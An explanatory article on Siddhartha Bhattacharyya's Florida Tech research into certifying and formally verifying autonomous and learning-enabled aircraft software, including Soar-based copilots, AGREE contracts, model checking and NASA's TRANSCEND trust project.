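# Siddhartha Bhattacharyya's research on assured autonomy and machine learning at Florida Tech

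## The research program, its sponsors and the certification problem

Siddhartha Bhattacharyya is a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology (Florida Tech) in Melbourne, Florida. He studies assurance, which means producing evidence and arguments that a system will behave safely in its intended use. He focuses mostly on aircraft and cars that operate with little human control. Some of these are learning-enabled, meaning that part of their behavior comes from machine learning, either fixed after training or still changing in use. He directs the ASSIST (Assured Safety, Security, and Intent with Systematic Tactics) lab. Much of the lab's aviation work concerns a software copilot for urban air mobility, a planned industry of short passenger flights within cities. In its papers, the lab calls such software an increasingly autonomous system, meaning that it performs more functions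 without a human than today's systems do.

According to his Florida Tech faculty profile, Bhattacharyya earned his doctorate at the University of Kentucky in 2005 and taught at Kentucky State University until 2012. His papers from those years deal with mission control for autonomous underwater vehicles and control of the electricity grid. From 2013 to 2016 he was a senior research engineer at the Advanced Technology Center of Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer that is now part of Collins Aerospace. There he worked on research programs with NASA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Office of Naval Research. He then moved to Florida Tech, where he is an associate professor and chairs the program in computer science and software engineering.

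A 2016 patent from the Rockwell Collins years is on "verifiable autonomy", which its title calls a step towards a "pilot's license for autonomy". A license is an odd model for software, because regulators approve avionics by reviewing how engineers specified, built and tested them. An examiner licenses a human pilot based on training and a flight test, and does not examine how the pilot's brain works.

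### What certification expects

Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that an aircraft or its equipment meets safety rules. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The regulator makes its decision about the developer's work, called assurance, so a company can do a good deal of assurance and still not get certification.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a given property. For example, the engineers of a hypothetical cockpit alert want it to be on whenever the aircraft is low, and their software sounds it if the altimeter reads low. The model tracks whether the aircraft is high or low, whether the altimeter is working or has failed, and whether the alert is on or off, which gives eight combinations. Model checking is the automated kind of formal verification, in which a program searches the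 model's possible behaviors for a violation of the property. Here it would quickly find that if the altimeter fails while the aircraft is high and the aircraft then descends, the alert stays off. A sequence of steps like this that ends in a violation is called a counterexample.

The engineers can now change the rule so that a dead altimeter also sets off the alert, and then the property holds in every state the model can reach. Or they can keep the rule and record the assumption that the altimeter works. The property then holds only on flights where that assumption is true, and someone has to make sure it is. The same logic applies to real models, which have vastly more than eight states.

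The proof covers only the model. Engineers need failure records to find out how often altimeters fail, and simulator trials to find out whether pilots react to the alert in time. A safety case is a document that combines the proof with this other evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its main claim is about the whole alert, and it is supported by narrower claims, each with its own proof, test or record.

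Conventional certification works well for an alert of this sort. The core standard for airborne software is DO-178, now in version C, which recognizes formal proof through a supplement. As Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) explains, a supplement adds to or modifies the standard's objectives to suit a particular technology or method.

Suppose the engineers replace the altimeter and the rule with a neural network trained to judge from camera images whether the aircraft is low. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a September 2025 paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and Collins Aerospace, describes the problems that follow. Nobody has written down what "low" looks like, because the network learned that from its training images. An auditor trying to trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it finds numerical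 weights that no one can interpret.

Neural networks also make testing harder. Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because a branch that no test has reached may hide a fault. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can score 100 percent and the measure becomes meaningless. It is also uncertain how the network will perform on images unlike those in its training set, and whether a model trained on powerful laboratory computers will behave identically on a small processor in an aircraft.

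Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs and that its outputs are not random. The Air Current, an aviation news service, notes in its glossary that a "frozen" model on suitable hardware may be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. But there is no prior statement of what the output should be for all the inputs that matter, and no convincing way to show that the tests have covered them. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

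Software that keeps learning in flight is even harder to certify, because it changes after the regulator has approved it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024 therefore separates "learned" AI, which stays as designed, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation, and calls for different assurance methods for each.

The FAA addresses the ASSIST lab's main subject in the same roadmap, writing that AI "cannot be a copilot", though it can perform autopilot functions and affect how pilots work. The FAA objects more to the word than to the software. "Copilot" wrongly suggests that a program can bear responsibility, which the FAA places on the designer, and that it will fail in the same ways as a human. In the lab's papers, the term is therefore most safely read to mean software that performs some of a copilot's tasks.

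### The 2015 report

Bhattacharyya met this problem while still in industry. In March 2015 NASA published *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a contractor report by Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015). Two of its five authors worked at Rockwell Collins and three at Smart Information Flow Technologies, a research company in Minneapolis. They surveyed adaptive control algorithms, which adjust themselves in flight when conditions worsen, and AI software meant to take over decisions from pilots. They sorted the approaches into categories and identified the obstacles to certifying each. They concluded that civil certification rests on the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behavior before it operates. Adaptive algorithms do not fit this requirement, because they are useful for responding to conditions that nobody specified.

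Rushby (2009) had already argued in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* that certification by fixed standards works in conservative fields, where standards can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, but is likely to work less well where innovation moves faster than experience accumulates. He proposed safety cases as the alternative. The 2015 report matters here mainly because it started a line of work. At Florida Tech, Bhattacharyya continued to work on the report's question of what evidence could substitute for a complete specification, and his newest project also involves safety cases.

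### Where US guidance stands in late 2026

More than ten years later, the United States has a roadmap and a case-by-case procedure for learning-enabled avionics, but the standard is still a draft.

The case-by-case procedure is the issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant settle how a novel design can meet existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the most important example so far. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The company described the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and process to the FAA, and supplied test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper. Collins had chosen the function because it carried little risk. Regulators grade airborne functions from level A, where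 a fault could be catastrophic, to level E, where a fault has no effect on safety. This one was level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The case shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but it provides little evidence about software that acts by itself in an emergency.

The engineering bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the draft standard, which is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its target date has slipped at least once. In August 2025, their slide deck for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, due on December 31, 2026. The Air Current reports that the first version will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labeled with the right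 answers. It will not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions to prefer from rewards and penalties. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of that gap for June 2027. The ASSIST lab used reinforcement learning when it added learning to its copilot, so the first version would not cover that design even if it were published on time.

There are other signs that the certification of learned components remains unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Department of Transportation's archive, still recommends developing AI-specific standards and certification processes, though the project behind it ended in September 2024. On September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policies. In August, Inman, Fischer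 and colleagues (2026) reported in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* that Congress was considering a bipartisan bill under which the FAA would have to set out publicly how it intends to improve its handling of issue papers. The bill concerns advanced air mobility, the wider field that includes urban air mobility and its electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. It would speed up the procedure that applicants now use, but would not settle what evidence a learned component needs.

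Natasha Neogi of NASA's Langley Research Center, a co-author on many of the lab's papers, listed the consequences of the delay in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (2024), which she prepared for an FAA meeting that March. They include uneconomic development costs and slow adoption, but also risks that nobody knows about or can manage.

### Sponsors and awards

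Bhattacharyya's faculty profile lists seven funded projects at Florida Tech.

| Project | Sponsor | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Human-Machine Interaction for Increasingly Autonomous Systems | NASA Langley | February 2020 to December 2023 | Design and assurance of autonomous agents for urban air mobility |
| A Multidisciplinary Approach to Internet-of-Things Cybersecurity Research | Office of Naval Research | May 2020 to August 2021 | Generating security strategies with formal models; research training for officer cadets |
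| Model-Based Systems Engineering for Tactical Data Link Systems | Office of Naval Research | August 2021 | Automated analysis of different systems joined for one mission |
| Automated Data Labeling and Assurance for Autonomous Aircraft Vision System | NASA Langley | July 2024 to July 2025 | Reusing image classifiers from one setting in another |
| Modeling and Analysis Toolkit for Realizable Intrinsic Cognitive Security (MATRICS) | DARPA | July 2024 to 2027 | Formal methods against attacks on the perception and thinking of people who use mixed-reality headsets |
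| Trustworthy Resilient Autonomous Agents for Safe City Transportation in the Evolving New Decade (TRANSCEND) | NASA University Leadership Initiative | August 2025 to 2028 | Trust in learning-enabled aviation safety systems |
| Digital Engineering: fiber optics systems | Listed as "with CFD" | No dates | Model-based design and analysis of fiber optic systems |

NASA sponsors all three aviation projects. The first matches the lab's copilot studies in subject and dates, and the 2024 award fits the lab's work on taxiway images. The naval and DARPA projects apply similar modeling methods to security and communications. The list has no award from the FAA, whose role here is as the regulator that the evidence would have to satisfy.

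### TRANSCEND

TRANSCEND is the largest of these projects in scope. Bhattacharyya leads the engineering side, and Meredith Carroll, a professor of aviation human factors at Florida Tech, leads the human side. In March 2025, NASA chose it as one of three projects in the eighth round of its University Leadership Initiative, which funds university-led teams. NASA said the three teams would together receive up to $20.7 million over three years, but gave no separate figure for Florida Tech.

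The academic partners in NASA's notice were Penn State, North Carolina A&T, the University of Florida, Stanford and Santa Fe College, a community college in Gainesville. Florida Tech's *Meet the Team* page now also lists an investigator from the University of Alabama. The two companies taking part are ResilienX, of Syracuse, New York, and Collins Aerospace, the successor to Bhattacharyya's former employer.

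The project starts from a difference in what engineers and operators mean by "trustworthy", which Bhattacharyya and Carroll explain in Florida Tech's May 2025 announcement, *NASA Asks Researchers to Help Define Trustworthiness in Autonomous Systems*. Engineers ask whether a system performs as designed. Operators, who may be pilots, air traffic controllers or maintenance staff, ask whether it performs as they expect, and their expectations do not always match the design. For example, an engineer who has proved the property of the made-up alert, assuming a working altimeter, can fairly call the alert trustworthy, but a pilot who does not know about that assumption expects a warning whenever the aircraft is low, even without a working altimeter.

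Bhattacharyya's second point is therefore that the designers' assumptions must accompany the system into use. He asks how to "convey assumptions for trust, from design time to operation", so that people can rely on an intelligent system and know when it is going to fail. He is thinking especially of learning-enabled systems, whose operators need to trust that the software will alert them when a human should take over, for instance because it has met a situation outside its training. Such alerts are hard to provide. Software can often detect a failed altimeter, but it has no obvious way to check the assumption that an image resembles its training images.

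Florida Tech's *Transcend*, the project's home page, turns this into three aims. A safety system should be *trustworthy*, with accurate, robust and reliable outputs. Operators should *believe* it to an appropriate degree, neither too much nor too little. They should also be able to *rely upon* it because its outputs are useful, timely and actionable. A system can meet one aim and miss another. Pilots who have had too many false alarms may ignore a correct warning, and a correct warning they believe doesn't help if it comes too late.

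The systems here are safety tools rather than copilots. They support what NASA and its partners call in-time system-wide safety assurance, which means watching a whole operation for risks, assessing them, and reducing them soon enough to matter. Florida Tech's *TRANSCEND Technical Challenge Areas* divides the work into four parts.

1. **Models and measures of trust.** The team compares how human factors, formal methods, machine learning and explainable AI (methods that show people why a model gave an output) each define and measure trustworthiness. It wants a single theoretical framework that connects the designer's view with the operator's.
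2. **Design methods and tools.** The researchers are working out how to examine a learning-enabled system's trustworthiness. Their means include formal methods, explanations, models that handle both images and text, and simulator studies with people at the controls.
3. **Integration, simulation and evaluation.** With the industry partners, the team plans to combine these methods and demonstrate them in simulated air mobility operations, with an agreed set of measurements.
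4. **A safety case.** The team is building a safety case for in-time safety assurance, with data as evidence, and testing it with companies in the industry.

The fourth part is meant to produce the main product, a Safety Case Toolkit. Practitioners would use it to assemble the argument and evidence that their own system can perform its safety function. The 2025 announcement also mentions development guidelines and suggested safety measures for engineers. Bhattacharyya and Carroll hope the toolkit will lay the groundwork for a process of certifying learning-enabled systems. However, the FAA is not among the named partners, and a safety case can support certification only if the regulator accepts that form of argument.

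Training has moved fastest. The University of Florida leads an effort to bring AI safety into community college teaching, and held the first session from May 5 to 8, 2026. According to the University of Florida's *Santa Fe College Instructors Engage in Hands-On AI Safety Training* (2026), eight Santa Fe instructors attended, from fields as different as physics, psychology and English, and they needed no background in AI. Sandip Ray, who leads the Florida group, wants to reach community colleges across the state. At a summer academy, high school students monitored automated flight controls, made decisions about the flight plan, and then discussed how much they had trusted the system.

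In its account of the project's first year, Florida Tech also mentions an October 2025 careers event for more than 100 students and a June 2026 annual review where students presented research posters. The account includes no measurements of trust and no test of a safety system.

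## Proving how a rule-based copilot behaves

The ASSIST lab worked on copilots made entirely of hand-written rules before it tried to assure one that learns. Engineers can read each rule, but the order in which the rules fire depends on the flight, and nobody can check all the possible sequences by hand. The lab therefore translates the rules into a language that a model checker can search.

The lab writes its copilots in Soar, a software architecture for rule-based agents modeled on human cognition. A Soar agent keeps the facts it needs, such as airspeed and flight mode, in a working memory. When a rule's conditions match the memory, its actions change the memory, which may make other rules match. Rules usually come in pairs, one proposing an operation and the other carrying it out.

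Soar has no formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what every program does), so a model checker cannot check its rules directly. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, an early poster by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues from Florida Tech and Rockwell Collins, describes turning pilots' checklists into Soar rules and then into formal models. The poster calls cognitive architectures like Soar "not rigorously analyzable" because their constructs are so complex.

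### The 2018 engine-failure study

In 2018 Bhattacharyya, Neogi and three colleagues published an automatic translator from Soar to Uppaal, a model checker for systems in which timing matters. They tried it on a 15-rule agent that acted as the pilot who is not flying during an airliner's takeoff. The agent watched the instruments, called out speeds, and had to tell the crew to abandon the takeoff if an engine failed while the aircraft could still stop on the runway.

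The translator turned each rule into a small machine with two states, Start and Run. The machine could move from Start to Run only if the rule's conditions held, and the move changed the agent's variables as the rule's actions specified. After each move, a scheduler checked whether the agent had reached its goal. If not, it triggered another rule whose conditions held.

The researchers also flew the agent in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, but those flights did not reveal one of its flaws. When nothing changes in its memory, Soar registers an impasse and starts looking for a subgoal. To prevent this, the researchers had made the agent count without an upper limit while it waited. In the simulator, something always happened before the number grew too large. Uppaal's search included long stretches without events in which the counter overflowed, so the copilot could have timed out during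 a quiet period. For the engine-failure version, Uppaal proved that the agent makes the call to abandon the takeoff when it should.

The translator handled only part of Soar. For example, it left out arithmetic and covered only two of the twelve kinds of preference Soar uses to rank competing operations. The approach also had no requirements drawn from research on how people work with machines, and no model of the larger system around the agent.

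### Requirements from two-pilot crews

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) added both in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. In their NASA-funded project, AHMIIAS (Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems), Florida Tech and Collins Aerospace worked together to build a copilot for urban air mobility. The work had four phases: requirements, architecture, implementation, and a final phase of testing and formal verification.

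The team based the requirements on Crew Resource Management, the training in which airline pilots learn to work as a crew. Pilots are taught to wait for an acknowledgement after telling a colleague something, so the copilot waits for one too. They are also taught that the pilot in command listens to the rest of the crew but makes the final decision, and in this design the pilot in command is always the human. These habits determine what the interface must include. Because the copilot can detect a bad sensor, it needs a way to show the pilot what it has found, and the pilot needs a way to answer.

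The team then wrote two scenarios. In the unreliable sensor scenario, the aircraft flies between tall buildings that disturb its GPS signal. It can also get its position from lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks the aircraft's movements. The copilot detects that GPS disagrees with the other two, calculates the position without it and alerts the pilot, who can accept or reject the assessment that GPS is unreliable.

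In the aborted landing scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot sees it and aborts the landing, which brings up a rerouting checklist. The copilot reminds the pilot about the faulty GPS, computes routes to other landing sites and presents the best one with its reasons. The pilot either accepts it or asks for the alternatives and picks one. The team chose the two scenarios so that the copilot would notice the problem first in one and the pilot would in the other.

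### An architecture with a pilot in it

The team described the system in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard language for embedded, real-time systems. An AADL model specifies a system's components and the connections between them. This model includes the copilot, a human pilot, three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels, because it is too late to abort the landing once the aircraft is down.

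The team described behavior using the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment (AGREE), which gives each component an assume-guarantee contract stating what it will do if its inputs meet stated assumptions. AGREE tries to prove properties of one layer of an architecture from the properties of the components below it, according to Loonwerks' online documentation, *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)*.

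Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives a toy example with two components. Component A guarantees an output below twice its input, and component B guarantees an output below its input plus 15. Both contracts assume an input below 20. If A feeds B and the system receives only inputs below 10, A's output stays below 20. This satisfies B's assumption, so B's output stays below 35. The proof doesn't depend on how A and B work internally, which makes large systems manageable, but the result holds only if each component meets its contract.

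The pilot also has a contract, which records what the designers expect the pilot to do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can impose requirements on a human as they can on software. The main expectation is that the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" one time step after the copilot reports an unreliable sensor. Engineers can check such expectations with people in a simulator, and the display can enforce some of them, for example by graying out the abort option outside the landing phase.

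Under its contract, the copilot judges a sensor reliable if its position reading is close enough to that of at least one other sensor, with limits that depend on height above the ground. It keeps using the same sensor unless the pilot agrees that this sensor is unreliable and a reliable one is available, in which case it switches to the sensor it has recommended.

AGREE used these contracts to prove nine properties of the human-machine team. Some follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, there can never be exactly one reliable sensor, because if GPS is close to lidar, then lidar is close to GPS. "Reliable" here means only that sensors agree, so two sensors with the same error would both count as reliable.

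The property that best shows how the contracts work together states when an unreliable sensor may remain in use. For GPS, which is sensor 1 in the model, it is:

(active = 1 ∧ ¬reliable₁) ⇒ (disagree₁ ∨ prev(reliable₁) ∨ ¬prev(available))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", ⇒ means "implies", and "prev" gives a value from one time step earlier. "Available" means there is a reliable sensor to use. In words, if the aircraft is using GPS and GPS is unreliable, then the pilot has rejected the copilot's judgement, or GPS was still reliable one step earlier, or there was no reliable sensor one step earlier. The first step has no predecessor, so the model sets both earlier values to true.

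To see why this holds, suppose that GPS is active and unreliable and that none of the three exceptions applies. Then GPS was already unreliable one step earlier, so the copilot reported it, and the pilot's contract requires an answer now. The answer is not "disagree", so it must be "agree". The copilot had recommended an available, reliable sensor, so it now switches to that sensor. GPS is then no longer active, which contradicts the assumption. The aircraft also cannot have just switched to GPS, because the copilot's contract allows it to recommend only reliable sensors. The argument depends on the pilot answering. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that the property fails when the pilot stays silent.

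### From Soar rules to nuXmv

The copilot is a Soar agent with seven groups of rules: initialization, error detection, unreliable sensor, landing, aborted landing, final touchdown and idling. The team connected it to X-Plane and flew it in a model of the AgustaWestland AW609, a tiltrotor. A separate Java program does the calculations, such as comparing sensor positions, finding nearby airports and planning routes over less populated areas. A test panel adds errors to the GPS reading.

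The AGREE proof applies to this agent only if the agent meets the copilot's contract. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Jennifer Davis of Collins Aerospace, the project's principal investigator, treats checking this as a separate task from verifying the team. For this task, the researchers wrote a translator from Soar to nuXmv, a model checker that handles integers and real numbers as well as variables with a fixed list of values.

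Take the agent's takeoff rule. Its conditions are that the agent's state has the name "takeoff", the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. When all of these hold, the rule prints the throttle value and proposes the operator "takeoff" (an operator is an operation that a Soar agent can select). The translator first collects the variables and writes out Soar's abbreviations in full. It then turns the conditions into one case of a formula for the operator's next value. With shortened variable names, the result is:

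next(operator) = takeoff, if phase = run ∧ name = takeoff ∧ mode = vertical ∧ throttle < 0.9

next(operator) = operator, otherwise

The variable "phase" reproduces Soar's cycle. In the "start" phase, the model checks which rules' conditions hold, and in the "run" phase it applies the selected rule. The "otherwise" line keeps the operator unchanged when the conditions fail. Soar does this by default, but nuXmv lets a variable with no stated next value take any value. The model omits the print command because it has no effect on the flight.

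The translator does the same for the other rules. It works out each variable's type from how the rules use it, sets the starting values, builds the start-and-run cycle, and writes the cases that choose an operator, followed by those for the other variables that rules change. When several rules could apply, it lists those with a priority first, but it can only record whether a rule has priority, not how much. The 2021 paper gives the algorithm without proving that the translated model always behaves like the original. Neogi, Bhattacharyya and others published such a proof that year for translation into Uppaal's timed models.

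The team ran 24 queries on the unreliable sensor scenario, each taking 6 to 67 execution steps, and 26 on the aborted landing, each taking 44 to 140. Some queries tested whether the agent could ever reach a given situation, such as selecting the operator for the transition between flight modes. Others tested whether a condition always holds, such as the throttle never exceeding 1.0. A third kind tested responses, such as whether the agent always eventually marks the sensor as unreliable after the GPS error exceeds its limit.

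### The nine errors

Architecture analysis and formal verification together turned up nine errors, some of them in the verification apparatus itself.

| Kind of error | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Agent design | The agent had no response to the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because the Java interface was handling it |
| Agent design | The throttle conditions covered values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle went past 1.0 |
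| Agent design | The agent missed the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
| Agent design | The agent did not reset the abort command to "no" after dealing with it |
| Agent design | The agent did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it |
| Translation | The translator included an internal Soar marker that the model did not need |
| Translation | The translator declared some real-number variables as integers |
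| Agent requirement | The formula for choosing the recommended sensor had an error in its parentheses or order of operations |
| Operator requirement | The pilot's selection of a landing option came one time step too late |

Three of the five design errors concern the pilot's answers and commands, which a study of the software alone could easily have left out. The unchecked replacement sensor is the most serious error for the overall argument, because the proof about unreliable sensors relies on the copilot recommending only reliable ones, and the Soar agent did not do so. AGREE had proved a property of the architecture that did not hold for the software as built. The researchers found the difference while mapping requirements from AGREE to nuXmv. They proposed an algorithm for that mapping but had not yet developed it.

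They also found that the agent repeated operations when there was a delay between a Soar command and its effect in the Java program. They fixed this by storing a copy of each command until it took effect.

### How far the proofs reach

Even after the mapping, the properties in AGREE and nuXmv do not match exactly. The researchers designed the first Soar agent in parallel with the architecture, and the two ended up with different interfaces. For example, the agent has no variable for the recommended sensor. The logics also differ, with AGREE's formulas referring to the past and nuXmv's mostly to the future, which makes it awkward to express a variable's previous value. The team therefore carried over the intent of each requirement as closely as it could.

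For example, nuXmv proved a version of the sensor-switching contract in which the agent does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. But the original contract also specifies which sensor comes next, and an agent that switched from one faulty sensor to another could satisfy the nuXmv version.

The nuXmv proofs also depend on an input template, and hold only for aircraft and sensors that behave as it describes. The team took the template's constraints from the AW609's behavior in X-Plane, including the relationship between throttle and altitude and the thresholds that indicate a sensor error. When the researchers removed the template, nuXmv produced counterexamples. In one, the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle. In normal flight, this only means that the model lacked physics. Another counterexample is harder to dismiss. The sensors went wrong but returned to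 normal before the agent had diagnosed the fault, as a GPS signal could well do when an aircraft clears a tall building.

A successful proof can also be a sign that the model is broken. Soar does not declare variable types, so the translator has to infer them. When it inferred the wrong type for one variable, such as the air brake, every property that should have failed was proved. The researchers do not explain how, but a common cause is a contradiction that leaves a model with no possible behaviors, so none can violate a property. The team became suspicious because some properties were proved immediately. Including a few properties known to be false is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

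### Agreement among aircraft and ethical choices by cars

Bhattacharyya has also applied model checking to groups of aircraft that divide work without a central controller. In *Can Model Checking Assure, Distributed Autonomous Systems Agree*, Gupta, Bhattacharyya and Vadivel (2020) used Uppaal to model three drones serving one zone of a city. When a building requests service, a server broadcasts the request to the drones. Each drone checks that the request is authentic and that its own sensors and battery are in order. It then adds its distance from the building to a shared list, and the nearest drone takes the job. A fairness rule stops one drone from serving more than twice while others have not served.

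One counterexample showed that the server could broadcast a request before the drones had finished starting up, in which case no drone would receive or serve it. The researchers changed the logic to fix this design flaw and verified the corrected version.

They tested ten properties. Uppaal proved four, including the central one, that all three drones agree on which of them will serve. Another of the four requires that an available drone "shall always provide service", but the query establishes only that it can. The test for deadlock, a state the system cannot leave, failed, but the researchers examined the case and judged it harmless.

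The results table lists the other five properties as undecided, although the text describes the one on checking that requests are authentic as proved. Each search ran for about a minute and covered between 11,700 and 14,543 states before Uppaal lost its server connection. The model was unbounded, so the search had no natural end. The undecided properties include two of the most important for safety, that the group never chooses a drone with a low battery and that it never chooses one with a faulty sensor. The results therefore do not fully support the paper's conclusion that the model is "free of any flaws and inconsistencies".

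Gupta and colleagues recommend testing more than ten drones and moving the logic into a simulator. Florida Tech's *Publications* lists a January 2022 manuscript on translating formal models of multi-robot systems into simulations. It also lists *Ethical Decision Making by Autonomous Cars with Formal Verification*, a September 2021 paper by Averza, Kiran and colleagues that extends the lab's use of formal verification to ethical choices.

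## Adding learning to the copilot

The rule-based copilot warned about a sensor whenever its reading went outside limits that engineers had set. Pilots may prefer different limits. One may want to hear about every small GPS error, while another may find such warnings distracting on approach. Florida Tech and Collins Aerospace, joined by the company Soar Technology, therefore gave the copilot a way to learn when a pilot wants to be warned.

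Ganeriwala and colleagues limit what the copilot can learn. They measure a sensor's error by how far its position reading differs from those of the other sensors, and divide the errors into four ranges. The copilot never warns the pilot in the normal range and always does in the safety range. In the two ranges between, level 1 and level 2, it learns whether the pilot wants a warning for each of GPS, lidar and the IMU, which makes six yes-or-no preferences in total.

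The pilot can see what the copilot has learned. A map shows the aircraft's position according to each sensor and describes how far apart those positions are in familiar terms, such as within a building, within a block or across town. The severity bar next to the map has red sections where the copilot would warn the pilot and green sections where it would not.

### One learning cycle

With reinforcement learning, Soar assigns a number to each operator the agent could select and adjusts it based on the rewards that follow. For a level 2 GPS error, the agent chooses between the operators "warn" and "do not warn".

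In each training trial, the software introduces a random sensor error and the copilot decides whether to warn. If the decision matches the pilot's preference, the reward is +1, and if not, it is −1. Soar then adjusts the value of the operator it chose. In its simplest form, the update is:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the operator's value, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one reward moves the value.

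The copilot does not always pick the operator with the higher value, because it would then never find out whether the other one was better. One of the selection methods the team tried is the Boltzmann rule, which in its standard form gives the probability of a warning as:

P(warn) = e^(Q_warn/T) / (e^(Q_warn/T) + e^(Q_quiet/T))

T is called the temperature. At a high temperature the choice is close to a coin toss, and at a low one it is nearly always the operator with the higher value.

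The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the lab's experiments. In it, α is 0.3, T is 0.5, and both values start at 0, so the chance of a warning is 50 percent. If the copilot stays quiet about an error that the pilot wanted to know about, the reward is −1 and Q_quiet falls to −0.3, which raises the chance of a warning at the next such error to 65 percent. If the copilot then warns, it earns +1, which raises Q_warn to 0.3 and the chance of a warning to 77 percent. With the same two values, the chance would be only 53 percent at a temperature of 5 and 99.8 percent at a temperature of 0.1.

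Ganeriwala and colleagues tried high and low temperatures as well as simulated annealing, which starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. A bad cooling schedule can leave the agent with a poor choice or make training very slow.

The team used a rule of thumb to decide when to stop training, according to *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA-led review of this project and two others. The team ran 50 trials and watched the values. After about 35 trials, the value for warning had settled near 1.70 and the value for not warning near −1.60. Other starting values could have produced a different final threshold, and the review calls ending the training "more an art than a science". With rewards of ±1, the simple update above cannot move a value from 0 to outside the range −1 to 1, so the experiments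 must have calculated values or rewards differently. The review mentions that the selection methods changed the size of the reward.

Even after the values settle, the Boltzmann rule leaves some chance of the wrong choice. At an illustrative temperature of 1, with values of 1.70 for warning and −1.60 for staying silent, the copilot would stay silent about once in 28 times. That error rate is acceptable in training but hard to defend in flight. The obvious remedy is to lower the temperature almost to zero before the copilot flies.

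This remedy makes missing warnings harder to correct. In training, the software can penalize the copilot for a missing warning because it has access to what the pilot wanted, but in the cockpit the pilot can only accept or reject warnings that appear. If the copilot has wrongly learned not to warn about an error, the mistake could last indefinitely unless the copilot occasionally issues exploratory warnings.

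### Learning new rules by chunking

Reinforcement learning changes the numbers attached to existing choices, while Soar's other main learning mechanism, chunking, adds rules. When an agent resolves an impasse by solving a subgoal, chunking stores a rule. The rule's conditions are the facts the answer depended on, and its action is the answer. The next time those facts hold, the rule fires and the agent skips the reasoning.

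Neogi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Intelligent Systems*, applied the lab's verification methods to a learning agent that manages contingencies for a drone. Their example is a lost link, where the drone loses contact with its operator and there are four possible procedures. In a hypothetical case, an agent with no rule for choosing between landing nearby and flying home might work out that the battery is too low to get home, and choose to land. Chunking could then produce the rule "if the link is lost, the battery is low and a landing site is near, land there".

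An engineer can read such a rule, and the lab's translator can turn it into a Uppaal model in the same way as a handwritten one. But a proof about the old set of rules does not automatically cover the new set, since a new rule may fire before an old one or undo its effect. The early poster *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* sensibly has the agent learn offline and engineers verify the new rules before the agent uses them in operation. In the FAA's terms, such a system is "learned" rather than "learning" AI.

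The drone study did not examine how the agent works with a human, which is the main concern of the copilot project.

### Proofs around the learner

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 paper by Narayan, Ganeriwala and colleagues at the IEEE systems engineering conference SysCon, described the first version of the copilot that could learn. This version learned how early a pilot wanted to be warned about a potentially unreliable sensor. Davis and the NASA-led review both report that the team proved that the copilot met each of its requirements with this learning function added.

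Neither account explains how the model represented the learned threshold, so it is unclear how much the proof covers. If the model let the threshold take any value between the fixed limits, the proof covers every value the copilot could learn. If it used the value from one training run, engineers would have to repeat the proof after more training.

The January 2025 paper by Ganeriwala and colleagues is clearer about the limits of its proof. It extends the earlier architecture model, which has AGREE contracts for the copilot and pilot, to include learning about all three sensors. The copilot's contract now requires it to judge a sensor reliable in the normal range and unreliable in the safety range. The pilot's contract still requires a timely answer to each warning. The researchers used these two contracts to verify requirements for the whole human-machine team.

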